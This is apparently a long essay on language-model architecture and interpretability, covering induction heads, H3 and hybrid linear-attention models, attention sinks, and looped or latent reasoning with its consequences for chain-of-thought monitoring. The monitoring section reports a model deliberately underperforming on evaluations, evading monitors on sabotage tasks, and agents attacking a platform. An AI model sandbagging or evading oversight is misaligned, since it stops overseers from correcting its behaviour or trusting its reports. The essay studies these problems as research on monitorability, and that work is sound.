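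Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads, including versions that match similar words instead of identical ones, might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. It appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, in-context learning improved at that point instead.

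The evidence is strongest for small models without MLPs, where the researchers could disable heads and measure the effect. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

### H3 and the recall tests

Attention is good at this kind of lookup because it keeps information about every earlier token, in what engineers call the key-value cache. The drawback is that the cache grows with the text, and each new token has to be compared with all the previous ones. A state-space model instead summarises what it has read in a memory x of fixed size. Leaving out a term that passes the input straight through, it computes

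x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i

where u_i is the input at token i and y_i is the output. In the older versions, the matrices A, B and C are the same for every token. The layer therefore has no direct way to store a token only because it followed a particular other one, which is what the induction example requires.

By 2022, state-space models did well on audio but worse than transformers on text. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two small tests, and cited the argument of Olsson and colleagues that such skills account for most in-context learning. In the induction test, a model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In the associative recall test, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". These are the scores of two-layer models:

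| Layer | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (older state-space layer) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (older state-space layer) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues designed H3 to pass these tests. It combines two kinds of memory. The shift memory holds the last few inputs and moves each along by one place at every step, so [a, b, c] becomes [new, a, b]. The diagonal memory can hold information for the rest of the text. With queries Q, keys K and values V, which H3 computes from each token much as attention does, the layer's output is

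Q ⊙ diagonal(shift(K) ⊙ V)

In the example above, one part of the layer handles "a". At "2", the shift memory indicates that the previous token was "a". Multiplying this signal by the value of the current token writes "2" into the diagonal memory. At the other numbers the signal is zero, so this part writes nothing. When "a" appears again, the query multiplies the stored "2" and lets it through. The shift memory does the same job as the previous token head in a transformer.

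The researchers then trained models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web text. The hybrid versions used attention in two of their twelve layers. An ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 20.6 in the same experiment.

| Layer | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, the recall design helped a lot. H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, whereas Gated State Spaces, which was also designed for language, was 3.4 points behind. Adding two attention layers to each model removed almost all of that difference. The H3 hybrid was only 0.2 points better than the Gated State Spaces hybrid, and both beat the transformer. If the irreducible loss and exponent that Gundlach and colleagues estimated apply here, the transformer would need about 1.6 times as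 much compute to match the H3 hybrid. Most of that advantage came from combining the two kinds of layer, and very little came from H3's ability to pass the tests.

Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a varied collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

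### What the tests missed

H3 had nearly perfect scores on recall, but Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found that it and similar models were still bad at recall in real text. They trained 17 models, including H3 and its successor Hyena, and looked separately at tokens that complete a rare pair of tokens from earlier in the same passage. For example, a passage might mention "Tim Rice" and later "Tim", so that the model has to recall "Rice". These are the perplexities:

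| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125M weights | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena, 158M | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| H3, 168M | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

Recall tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the other designs. Hyena was slightly better than attention on all other tokens. Making Hyena larger didn't solve the problem, since an attention model with 70 million weights predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43).

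The earlier tests were too easy because they asked for one item, always at the same position, and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text often requires several recalls at varying distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. H3 and Hyena combine tokens using filters that are fixed after training, so they must learn one way to look back 9 tokens, another to look back 10, and so on. Attention compares the tokens themselves, so distance matters much less. Arora and colleagues proved that, for the harder task, these models need more width as the text gets longer, while attention does not.

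Researchers proposed a more realistic test, multi-query associative recall, and showed that a small amount of computation that adapts to the input was enough to fix the recall problem. Adding it to fewer than 10% of the layers produced models that beat the transformer. In the simplest versions, a rule located the repeated pairs. Prototypes that learned the positions also closed the gap with the transformer.

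*Zoology* is only loosely interpretability work. Its main finding came from sorting a model's errors by token type, which doesn't require knowing what happens inside the model.

### Better memories and hybrid models

Mamba, also from late 2023, made its memory updates depend on the input, so the model could store information selectively. Its designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, based its layer partly on H3's and used an induction task to motivate the input-dependent updates. In *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) credit this kind of selection with closing much of the gap to attention in tasks that depend on content, but say that attention is still better at exact retrieval.

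DeltaNet improved the way a memory replaces old information. In simple linear attention, the memory is a matrix to which each token adds a key and its value. If a text first pairs a key with 2 and later with 5, looking up the key returns 7. DeltaNet first checks what the memory returns for the key and then corrects it:

new memory = old memory + β·k·(v − current value for k)

With β = 1 and a key of length one, the update adds 5 − 2 = 3, and the lookup returns 5. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) describes how later designs built on this rule. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a factor at each step, so that old information fades. If the factor is 0.99, 37% of an entry remains after 100 tokens. Kimi Delta Attention lets parts of the memory fade at different rates, so after 100 tokens a part with a factor of 0.9 retains almost nothing, while a part with a factor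 of 0.999 retains 90%. Gated DeltaNet-2 lets the model control erasing and writing separately, and the paper reports the clearest gains on retrieval from long texts.

Even the improved memories have trouble with recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the *Zoology* analysis on models with about 340 million weights. On recall tokens, Kimi Delta Attention's loss was 0.12 higher than ordinary attention's, and 0.33 higher when the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens back. On the remaining 98% of tokens, its loss was 0.02 lower. Its average loss was therefore slightly lower, so the weakness could not be seen from pretraining loss alone.

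A lack of memory is only part of the explanation. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer specifically for recall, it retrieved 3,442 out of 4,096 pairs. Training on ordinary text may not reward recall enough for a model to learn it. In the last fifth of training, repeating sentences and giving more weight to predictions that depend on distant context lowered the loss on distant recall tokens to the level of a normally trained attention model. General language modelling got slightly worse.

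Developers have mostly chosen the simpler option of keeping some attention layers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with different memories and proportions of attention. The proportion hardly affected performance on ordinary language tasks, but more attention clearly improved recall. They recommend one attention layer for every three to six layers with a fixed memory. They also found that the memory that worked best on its own did not always work best in a hybrid. Similarly, H3's advantage nearly vanished when Fu and colleagues added attention.

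Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, combined three layers of Kimi Delta Attention with each layer of full attention, in a model with 48 billion weights that uses 3 billion per token. It outperformed a full-attention model trained in the same way. Because three quarters of the layers need no growing cache, it used up to 75% less cache memory, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. In smaller models, the researchers varied the proportions while keeping compute constant:

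| Fixed-memory layers per attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The hybrid is therefore at least as good as full attention on this measure, and much more efficient on long texts. Constraining memory improved both quality and efficiency, but nobody had done it to make the model interpretable.

Kimi (2026) announced K3 in July, a model from Moonshot AI that uses the same kind of attention and has 2.8 trillion weights. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, lists Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers. Kimi estimates that K3 improves about 2.5 times as efficiently with compute as its predecessor K2, but attributes this to several changes, including a sparser mixture of experts and better data. It is unknown how much the attention design alone contributed.

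Other developers use hybrids too. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0. The designs differ in how much recall tests shaped them:

| Design | Role of recall | Use in large models |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | tests determined the design of the layer | none known; research models up to 2.7B weights |
| Mamba | an induction task helped motivate the design | a successor, Mamba-2, in Granite 4.0 |
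| DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet | poor recall helped motivate the modern versions | Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | tests compared it with other memories | Kimi K3 |

The evidence that a finding changed the architecture is weakest for Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi Linear* reports that the mechanism did better than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 at multi-query recall and at reversing sequences, but it presents these results as an evaluation, so it is unclear whether they guided the design.

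### Did an interpretability finding make the difference?

H3 came up in 2023 when AI safety researchers were debating whether interpretability work was speeding up AI development. One objection was that no architecture inspired by such work had contributed to a leading model or kept its advantage as models grew. That was a fair description of H3 at the time, but the objection is harder to defend now that models with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights use designs from the same line of research.

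A small part of H3's mechanism seems to have survived. In its simplest form, the shift memory is a short convolution over recent tokens. Kimi Delta Attention also includes a short convolution, which covers four tokens in K3. The convolution still helps slightly, since removing it from a small version of *Kimi Linear* raised the perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70.

Potts (2025) claims more for interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He says the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, and he credits interpretability for Zeiler and Fergus's classifier and for improvements to vision transformers. But he counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, even if it relies on intuition and trial and error. By that definition, nearly every successful architecture change owes something to interpretability, including many that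 researchers would have found without looking inside a model.

For hybrids, the important question is what would have happened without the work on induction heads. Much of what they needed already existed:

- Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back to work from 1969 and 1982, and its use in machine learning to 2014 and 2016. Fu and colleagues took their version of the test from the 2016 paper.
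- Researchers had already applied DeltaNet's update rule to linear attention in 2021, a year before the paper on induction heads. The rule itself, known as the delta rule, dates from 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published it as a way to train a network's weights.
- Gated State Spaces, which failed the induction test, made nearly as good a hybrid as H3.

However, people don't always use an available test. Gated State Spaces was designed for language modeling, yet its layer scored 6.8% on a task that attention solves perfectly. Olsson and colleagues gave designers a reason to think this failure mattered for language, and Fu and colleagues acted on it within the year.

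The finding therefore probably sped up progress by helping designers choose which old problem to work on, but it is unlikely to have been essential. Models with a fixed memory do badly when they have to copy or extract information from long documents, so developers who wanted cheaper long contexts would have soon run into the problem themselves. They could also have tried adding a few attention layers without knowing why it worked. The 2023 objection overstates its claim about what has lasted, but its doubt about how much interpretability has contributed is still reasonable.

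### Are hybrids harder to interpret?

In the induction example, a researcher can see from the attention proportions that the final "cat" drew on "sat". A fixed memory mixes information from many tokens in the same matrix, so there is no equally direct record of which token a piece of information came from.

Zeng and colleagues traced retrieval in hybrid models. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They cut the model off at different depths and found that the answer first became available at layer 19, an attention layer. The three fixed-memory layers just before it computed which key to look up. When the researchers inserted those layers' output from a prompt about "banana" into a prompt about "ginger", the model gave the value for "banana" 99% of the time.

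Simply removing the layers would have been misleading. Without them, the share of layer 19's attention on the right pair fell from 83% to 6%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated.

The mechanism was similar across models. When layers from Qwen replaced the corresponding layers in a Granite model, which uses a different kind of memory, the combined model retrieved the right answer in 92–94% of cases without retraining. In larger Qwen models, however, a chain of layers jointly specified the key, with each layer guiding a different attention layer.

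So existing methods still work on hybrids, and having few attention layers can make it easier to find where a lookup happens. But hybrids are probably somewhat harder to interpret overall, because a researcher has to understand two kinds of layer and how they interact, and attention patterns cover only one of them. The test was artificially simple, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare the hybrids with matched transformers.

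### Attention sinks and registers

In many language models, attention heads direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are and with no apparent purpose. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in 2023. The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first tokens are always available.

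One solution is to let the head put little attention on any token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do this with a learned sink, an extra score for each head that is included in the softmax but corresponds to no token. If a head's match score with each of four tokens is 0, ordinary softmax gives each token 25% of the attention. With a learned sink of 3, each token gets 1/(4 + e³), or about 4%, and the sink gets the remaining 83%. The sink carries no information, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

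A gate applied after attention has a similar effect. It multiplies the head's output by numbers between zero and one that depend on the current token, so the model can switch off a head when its output isn't useful. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such gates improved performance and that models trained with them on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* gives two reasons for that improvement. The gate adds a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one, and it sets much of the output close to zero. The second effect also removes the sinks, so their absence isn't necessarily what caused the improvement. Engineers have used gates in neural networks for decades and could have tried them in attention without knowing about sinks.

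Kimi K3 has a gate on the output of its full-attention layers, so this change has reached very large models, but how much the gate itself helps them is unknown. *Kimi Linear* reports a test of a similar gate in fixed-memory layers, where removing it raised perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67. Replacing it with a Swish-based gate raised perplexity to 5.81, which was worse than having no gate. But fixed-memory layers don't use softmax, so this experiment can't measure what a model gains from losing its attention sinks.

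Vision transformers have a related problem. Researchers at Meta found that some models stored information about the whole image in patches of plain background, which left conspicuous artefacts in their attention maps. They fixed this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image and can hold this information instead. Meta's later DINOv3 models include them. Potts counts registers among the clearest successes of interpretability. The connection between interpretability and design is more direct here than for hybrids, because the researchers designed registers specifically to serve a function they had discovered inside the model.

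Registers also made the models slightly easier to interpret, since attention maps became cleaner and followed the objects in an image more closely. Learned sinks and gates may also help by showing when a head is doing nothing. With a gate, though, the attention pattern alone can mislead, because a head may attend strongly to a token while the gate switches off the head's output.

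## Reasoning in text and reasoning in hidden states

Most leading language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers adopted this because it made models much more capable, and it also let people read the reasoning. Newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning in hidden vectors instead of in text. This could make models cheaper to run but harder to monitor.

### Why writing extends a model's computation

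A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. The token's vector passes through the layers once, and attention can only bring in information already computed for earlier tokens by the same depth. In a model with 100 layers, a chain of steps in which each depends on the last can therefore span at most 100 layers, however long the prompt is.

A model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it produces goes back into the first layer as input, so a result from the last layer can start another pass. With 1,000 written tokens, the computation can run through up to 100,000 layers in sequence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information has no other route from a later layer back to an earlier one. The written reasoning, called a chain of thought, serves as the model's working memory.

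Writing out the steps can help a great deal, even in a small model. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on school-level maths problems. It solved 42.9% of them when trained to write out the steps and 16.5% when trained to answer directly. Today's reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching the right answer after a long chain of thought.

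People can usually follow the text because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words in their ordinary sense. The architecture creates the need to write but doesn't ensure that people can understand the text. A model could gradually give words private meanings, and Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning might encourage this if it rewards only final answers.

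### How much the text reveals

When models misbehave, their written reasoning often contains explicit signs of it, such as the phrase "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The text also helps investigators after an incident. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, 2026).

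The text is still an incomplete record, because a model also reasons inside its layers. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning and tasks where it only tends to do so. On the second kind of task, a model could leave out the incriminating reasoning and still complete the task.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

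OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. But models can do a growing number of tasks with little writing. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra can do much more than Sol without any chain of thought.

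Training can also make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that directly rewarding monitorability improved it, both in models that had become hard to monitor and in models that had not. It is unclear whether the improvement would persist after further training or under deliberate attempts to evade monitoring.

### The information in a word and in a vector

A hidden vector can hold far more information than a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂(65,536), or 16 bits. The model's hidden vectors each contain 5,280 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector takes up 84,480 bits, as much as 5,280 tokens.

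The real difference between a vector and a token is smaller than the bit counts suggest, because many of the bits in a vector are redundant or too imprecise to use. However, a predictable token also conveys much less than 16 bits. The model keeps its vectors after it writes a word and can still use them through attention when it processes later tokens. Only the path from the last layer back to the first is limited to a single token.

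Writing a token also commits the model to one option. If the model assigns a 40% probability to one next step and 35% to another, it has to write one of them, while a hidden-state vector could represent both.

### Feeding vectors back in place of words

Hao and colleagues widened this route with a method called Coconut:

1. The model reads a question, and its last layer produces a vector.
2. An ordinary model would use this vector to choose a token, then look up that token's own vector as the next input. Coconut skips both steps and feeds the last layer's vector straight back into the first layer.
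3. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", the model switches back to words and writes its answer.

The model could not learn this from questions and answers alone, so the researchers first trained it on solutions written in words, then replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. Training is also hard to run in parallel. When a solution is in words, all its tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process them at once. But each continuous thought depends on the one before, so six of them require seven passes through the model.

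These are the results for GPT-2 on the maths problems and on ProsQA, an artificial logic task that requires finding a path through a network of made-up categories:

| Method | Maths accuracy | Tokens or vectors generated | ProsQA accuracy | Tokens or vectors generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
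| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |
| Gradual training without vectors | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |

On maths, reasoning in vectors helped but did worse than reasoning in words. On ProsQA, Coconut easily beat written reasoning, which Hao and colleagues attribute to its ability to consider several paths at once. In one example, the model first gave the highest value (0.33) to a wrong branch, then switched to the right one. But a model given the same gradual training without vectors scored almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the training method.

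Continuous thoughts are partly readable. When the researchers translated the first one into words, it often matched an intermediate result in the calculation. Later experiments have still used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Coconut and a successor, CODI, on models with up to 4 billion weights. CODI trains its vectors to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in words, so it still depends on written reasoning during training.

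### Looping the same layers

A model can also do more computation before each word by using the same layers repeatedly. Geiping and colleagues built a model with 3.5 billion weights and only eight layers. Two layers process the input, the next four run in a loop, and the last two produce the prediction. Each pass through the loop computes

new state = R(input, old state)

where R stands for the four shared layers and the first state is random. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied during training, so that users could choose it later.

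The first two training runs failed. In one, the model ended up with the same hidden state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the old state, so 32 loops worked no better than one. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate fixed the problem.

After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 9.0% of the school-level maths problems, compared with 1.8% for a twin that passed through the four layers only once. But the looped model used far more compute. Geiping and colleagues say that training it took about as much compute per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. After 800 billion tokens, it did roughly as well as OLMo-7B on general tests, having used about 1.5 times as much compute. It was much better at maths, but its training data was also heavily weighted towards maths and code.

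Later models have used various numbers of loops. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, describes two of them:

| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, 3.5B weights | 8 (4 in the loop) | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking, 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2, 3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two loops helped only a little and made training slower and less stable. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that extra loops don't reliably improve results, particularly in Ouro.

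Looping saves memory for weights, but each pass still takes as much arithmetic as a separate set of layers would. The fairest test therefore holds compute constant. Raschka describes one such test from September 2026, SMELT, which compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion weights, not counting embeddings. Looping half the layers twice reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by an estimated 6.8–18%.

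Looped models can still write out their reasoning, and a few loops don't remove the need to do so. Suppose a task requires 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. A model with 100 layers has to write at least 1,000 tokens. Looping all its layers twice reduces the minimum to 500, and looping them 1,000 times reduces it to one. The danger to monitoring therefore depends mainly on how much sequential computation a model can do between tokens.

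### Does a frontier model use these designs?

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the report relied on an anonymous source, who said Astra used looped layers, also known as "recurrent depth".

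Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model used loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but notes that there was no official confirmation and that additional ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

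So one frontier developer probably uses looping in a limited form. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Astra replaces written reasoning with continuous thoughts.

It is also unclear whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. Pachocki says monitorability is declining for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to more intelligent models. This is plausible, since a better model can do more in the same number of layers. But OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, and outsiders would need a comparable model without loops to test it.

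Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. If looping gives OpenAI an advantage, competitors may copy it and use more loops, until models write down very little of their reasoning.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. Under this proposal, a developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would document that decision. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), AI developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

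Pachocki wrote the paper with others, including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research. It has also said it won't accept further degradation of monitorability beyond a limit, which Gizmodo notes it did not define.

One objection is that the text was never a reliable record, so there is little to preserve. Raschka makes a version of this point and adds that there is no strong evidence that looped models produce misleading reasoning more often than others. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is incomplete and that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. But a monitor can catch misbehaviour without seeing everything, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how useful a partial record can be.

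The objection is stronger against relying on the text alone, and it also counts against an unconditional promise to keep today's form of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training a model's reasoning directly might sometimes improve its behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

For now, reasoning in text doesn't seem to sacrifice much capability. Coconut did worse on maths than written reasoning, and SMELT's savings came from looping only twice. This could change if researchers learn to reliably train models with many loops.

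### Pathway

Losing written reasoning would matter less if people could read the hidden states instead. The company Pathway has promoted both reasoning without words and an architecture designed for interpretability.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduced the architecture, BDH. BDH's activations are sparse and never negative, and it stores what it has read in connections between neurons, which Pathway calls synapses. Pathway found that BDH models with 10 million to 1 billion weights performed similarly to GPT-2-style transformers trained on the same data. It also found individual synapses that grew stronger when the text referred to a particular concept. These results are promising, but GPT-2's design dates from 2019, and the models were very small by current standards.

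*BDH-CQ* (2026) adds recurrent reasoning in hidden states. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued in an interview that putting reasoning into words is not the best way to do it (Lorica, *What Comes After Transformers?*, 2026). The interview discusses a BDH model with 150 million weights and its results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes that other small recurrent models can solve such puzzles, as well as Sudoku and mazes. Puzzle scores measure capability, but they don't show whether a person could follow the model's reasoning.

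Synapses that track concepts would not be enough to replace a readable chain of thought. They might show that a model's reasoning involved passwords and a company's servers, but a monitor would also need to know whether the plan was to protect the servers or break into them.

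## What decided whether a constraint was adopted

As far as is publicly known, no large developer adopted any of the eight designs because people could understand it. The closest exception is OpenAI's reported decision to limit looping in Astra to keep the model's reasoning readable. For the redesigned layers, this table uses SoLU, which researchers tested at the largest scale.

| Design | Original motive | Largest scale | Cost or gain | Fit with AI chips | Use by large developers | Did legibility survive? |
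|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | accuracy on images | 4 billion images | about equal to transformers | good | standard until about 2020, now mainly in small models | never a goal |
| Rotational symmetry | accuracy in physics | 113 million structures | close to unconstrained models | fair, with better software | mixed; AlphaFold 3 dropped it | only the guarantee about rotations |
| Readable layers (SoLU) | legibility | 50 billion weights | almost none | good | none known | mostly lost at the largest size |
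| Weight sparsity | legibility | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | very poor | research only | yes, for simple tasks |
| Mixture of experts | efficiency | trillions of weights | large saving, measured in smaller models | good | standard | partly, inside the experts |
| Concept layer | legibility | 8 billion weights | unknown, as no matched model exists | good | none known | only in the last step |
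| Fixed-memory layers | cheaper long texts | 2.8 trillion weights | up to 75% less cache memory, measured at 48 billion | good, with special code | Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Nvidia, IBM | probably somewhat worse |
| Written reasoning | capability | frontier models | large gain, but many more tokens | poor | nearly universal | partly, and declining |

### Five possible conditions

Large developers adopted three of the six language-model designs: mixtures of experts, fixed-memory layers and written reasoning. Several conditions might explain why, but each fits at least one case poorly.

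Designs that keep parallel chips busy have an advantage, but this alone doesn't explain which ones developers adopted. Mixtures of experts keep chips busy because their idle weights form whole blocks, while weight-sparse transformers don't because their zeros are scattered. SoLU runs almost as fast as an ordinary layer, yet developers did not adopt it. Written reasoning fits the hardware badly because a model has to produce its tokens one after another. In a technical post on its 2026 Rubin chip, Nvidia describes token generation as limited by memory. Developers accepted the slow generation because the gain in capability was so large.

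An overhead that shrinks as models grow should appeal to developers of the largest models. The Prototype Transformer is consistent with this, since its disadvantage seemed to grow with model size and no large developer adopted it. The concept layer is not, since it takes up a smaller share of larger models but has not spread beyond Guide Labs.

Whether a constraint is true of the problem seems to affect whether it becomes harmful at scale more than whether developers adopt it. Rotational symmetry is exact and has not become a clear handicap in simulations, but AlphaFold 3 dropped it anyway. Developers adopted fixed-memory layers even though a summary of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text, and they added a few attention layers to handle the exceptions.

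Convolution became less common partly because transformers can learn similar patterns from large datasets. More data could not have replaced the three designs that developers adopted. Mixtures reduce arithmetic, fixed-memory layers reduce cache memory, and writing lets a model do more steps in sequence. More data doesn't make a model legible either, but developers did not adopt constraints for that purpose. Post hoc methods are a partial substitute. Zhang and colleagues list over 200 papers that use such methods on existing models, including work to improve alignment, capability and efficiency.

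Finally, a change is easier to adopt if the rest of the training recipe can stay the same. This was true of SwiGLU, which spread, but also of bilinear layers, which did not. Mixtures of experts spread even though they needed load balancing, more memory and new software.

The three adopted designs share a simpler trait, which is that each gave developers much more of something they were already paying for. The gain needed for adoption also depends on how well a design fits the hardware and how easy it is to tune. But with only eight cases and five conditions, almost any rule can be made to fit, so it helps to look at a larger sample of architectural changes.

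### How often architectural changes help

Most changes to the transformer do little to improve it when someone other than their inventors tests them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues at Google compared 51 variants with a standard model of 223 million weights. Only 15 ended with a lower loss than the standard model, and eight of those lowered it by more than 0.02. Five of the eight used gated layers from the SwiGLU family, and the other three stored about two to five times as many weights as the standard model.

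The bilinear layer was one of the five and achieved about 80% of SwiGLU's improvement. It was not adopted, even though it passed a test that most designs meant purely for performance or efficiency failed.

Poor tuning could explain some of the failures. To check, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which reuses the same layers in a loop. The best one lowered its early-training loss from 2.40 to 2.27, still above the standard model's 2.18. But a failed test doesn't rule out an idea permanently, and looping has since returned in a form that saves compute.

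In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes. Their models had 1.2 billion weights and used the same data and training settings. Six changes raised the average score on 12 language tests, six lowered it and seven made no clear difference.

When many changes are tested, some can also pass by luck. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Two improvements passed a stricter threshold that allows for this. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed in all three attempts to train a model with 3 billion weights.

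The other, Softpick, makes attention sparse. It subtracts the average share of attention from each token's share and sets negative results to zero. If four tokens receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the attention, the average is 25%, so the first keeps 45% and the others get nothing. The original work on Softpick reported that it eliminates attention sinks. It might therefore improve performance and also make attention easier to read, but this study didn't test legibility. The performance gain was also small, with an average score of 49.2% against 48.3%.

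At 3 billion weights, Softpick fell from first to sixth among the completed models, while a combination that had ranked seventh came first. All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the standard model. But Zhao and colleagues trained the standard model only once at this size, so a single unlucky run of it could have made all seven look better.

Rankings can change much more over a wider range of sizes. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, a convolutional language model nearly matched the ordinary transformer at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47. At the largest size, the convolutional model's loss was 1.75 and the transformer's was 1.49. The transformer's loss fell by about 0.54 for each tenfold increase in computation.

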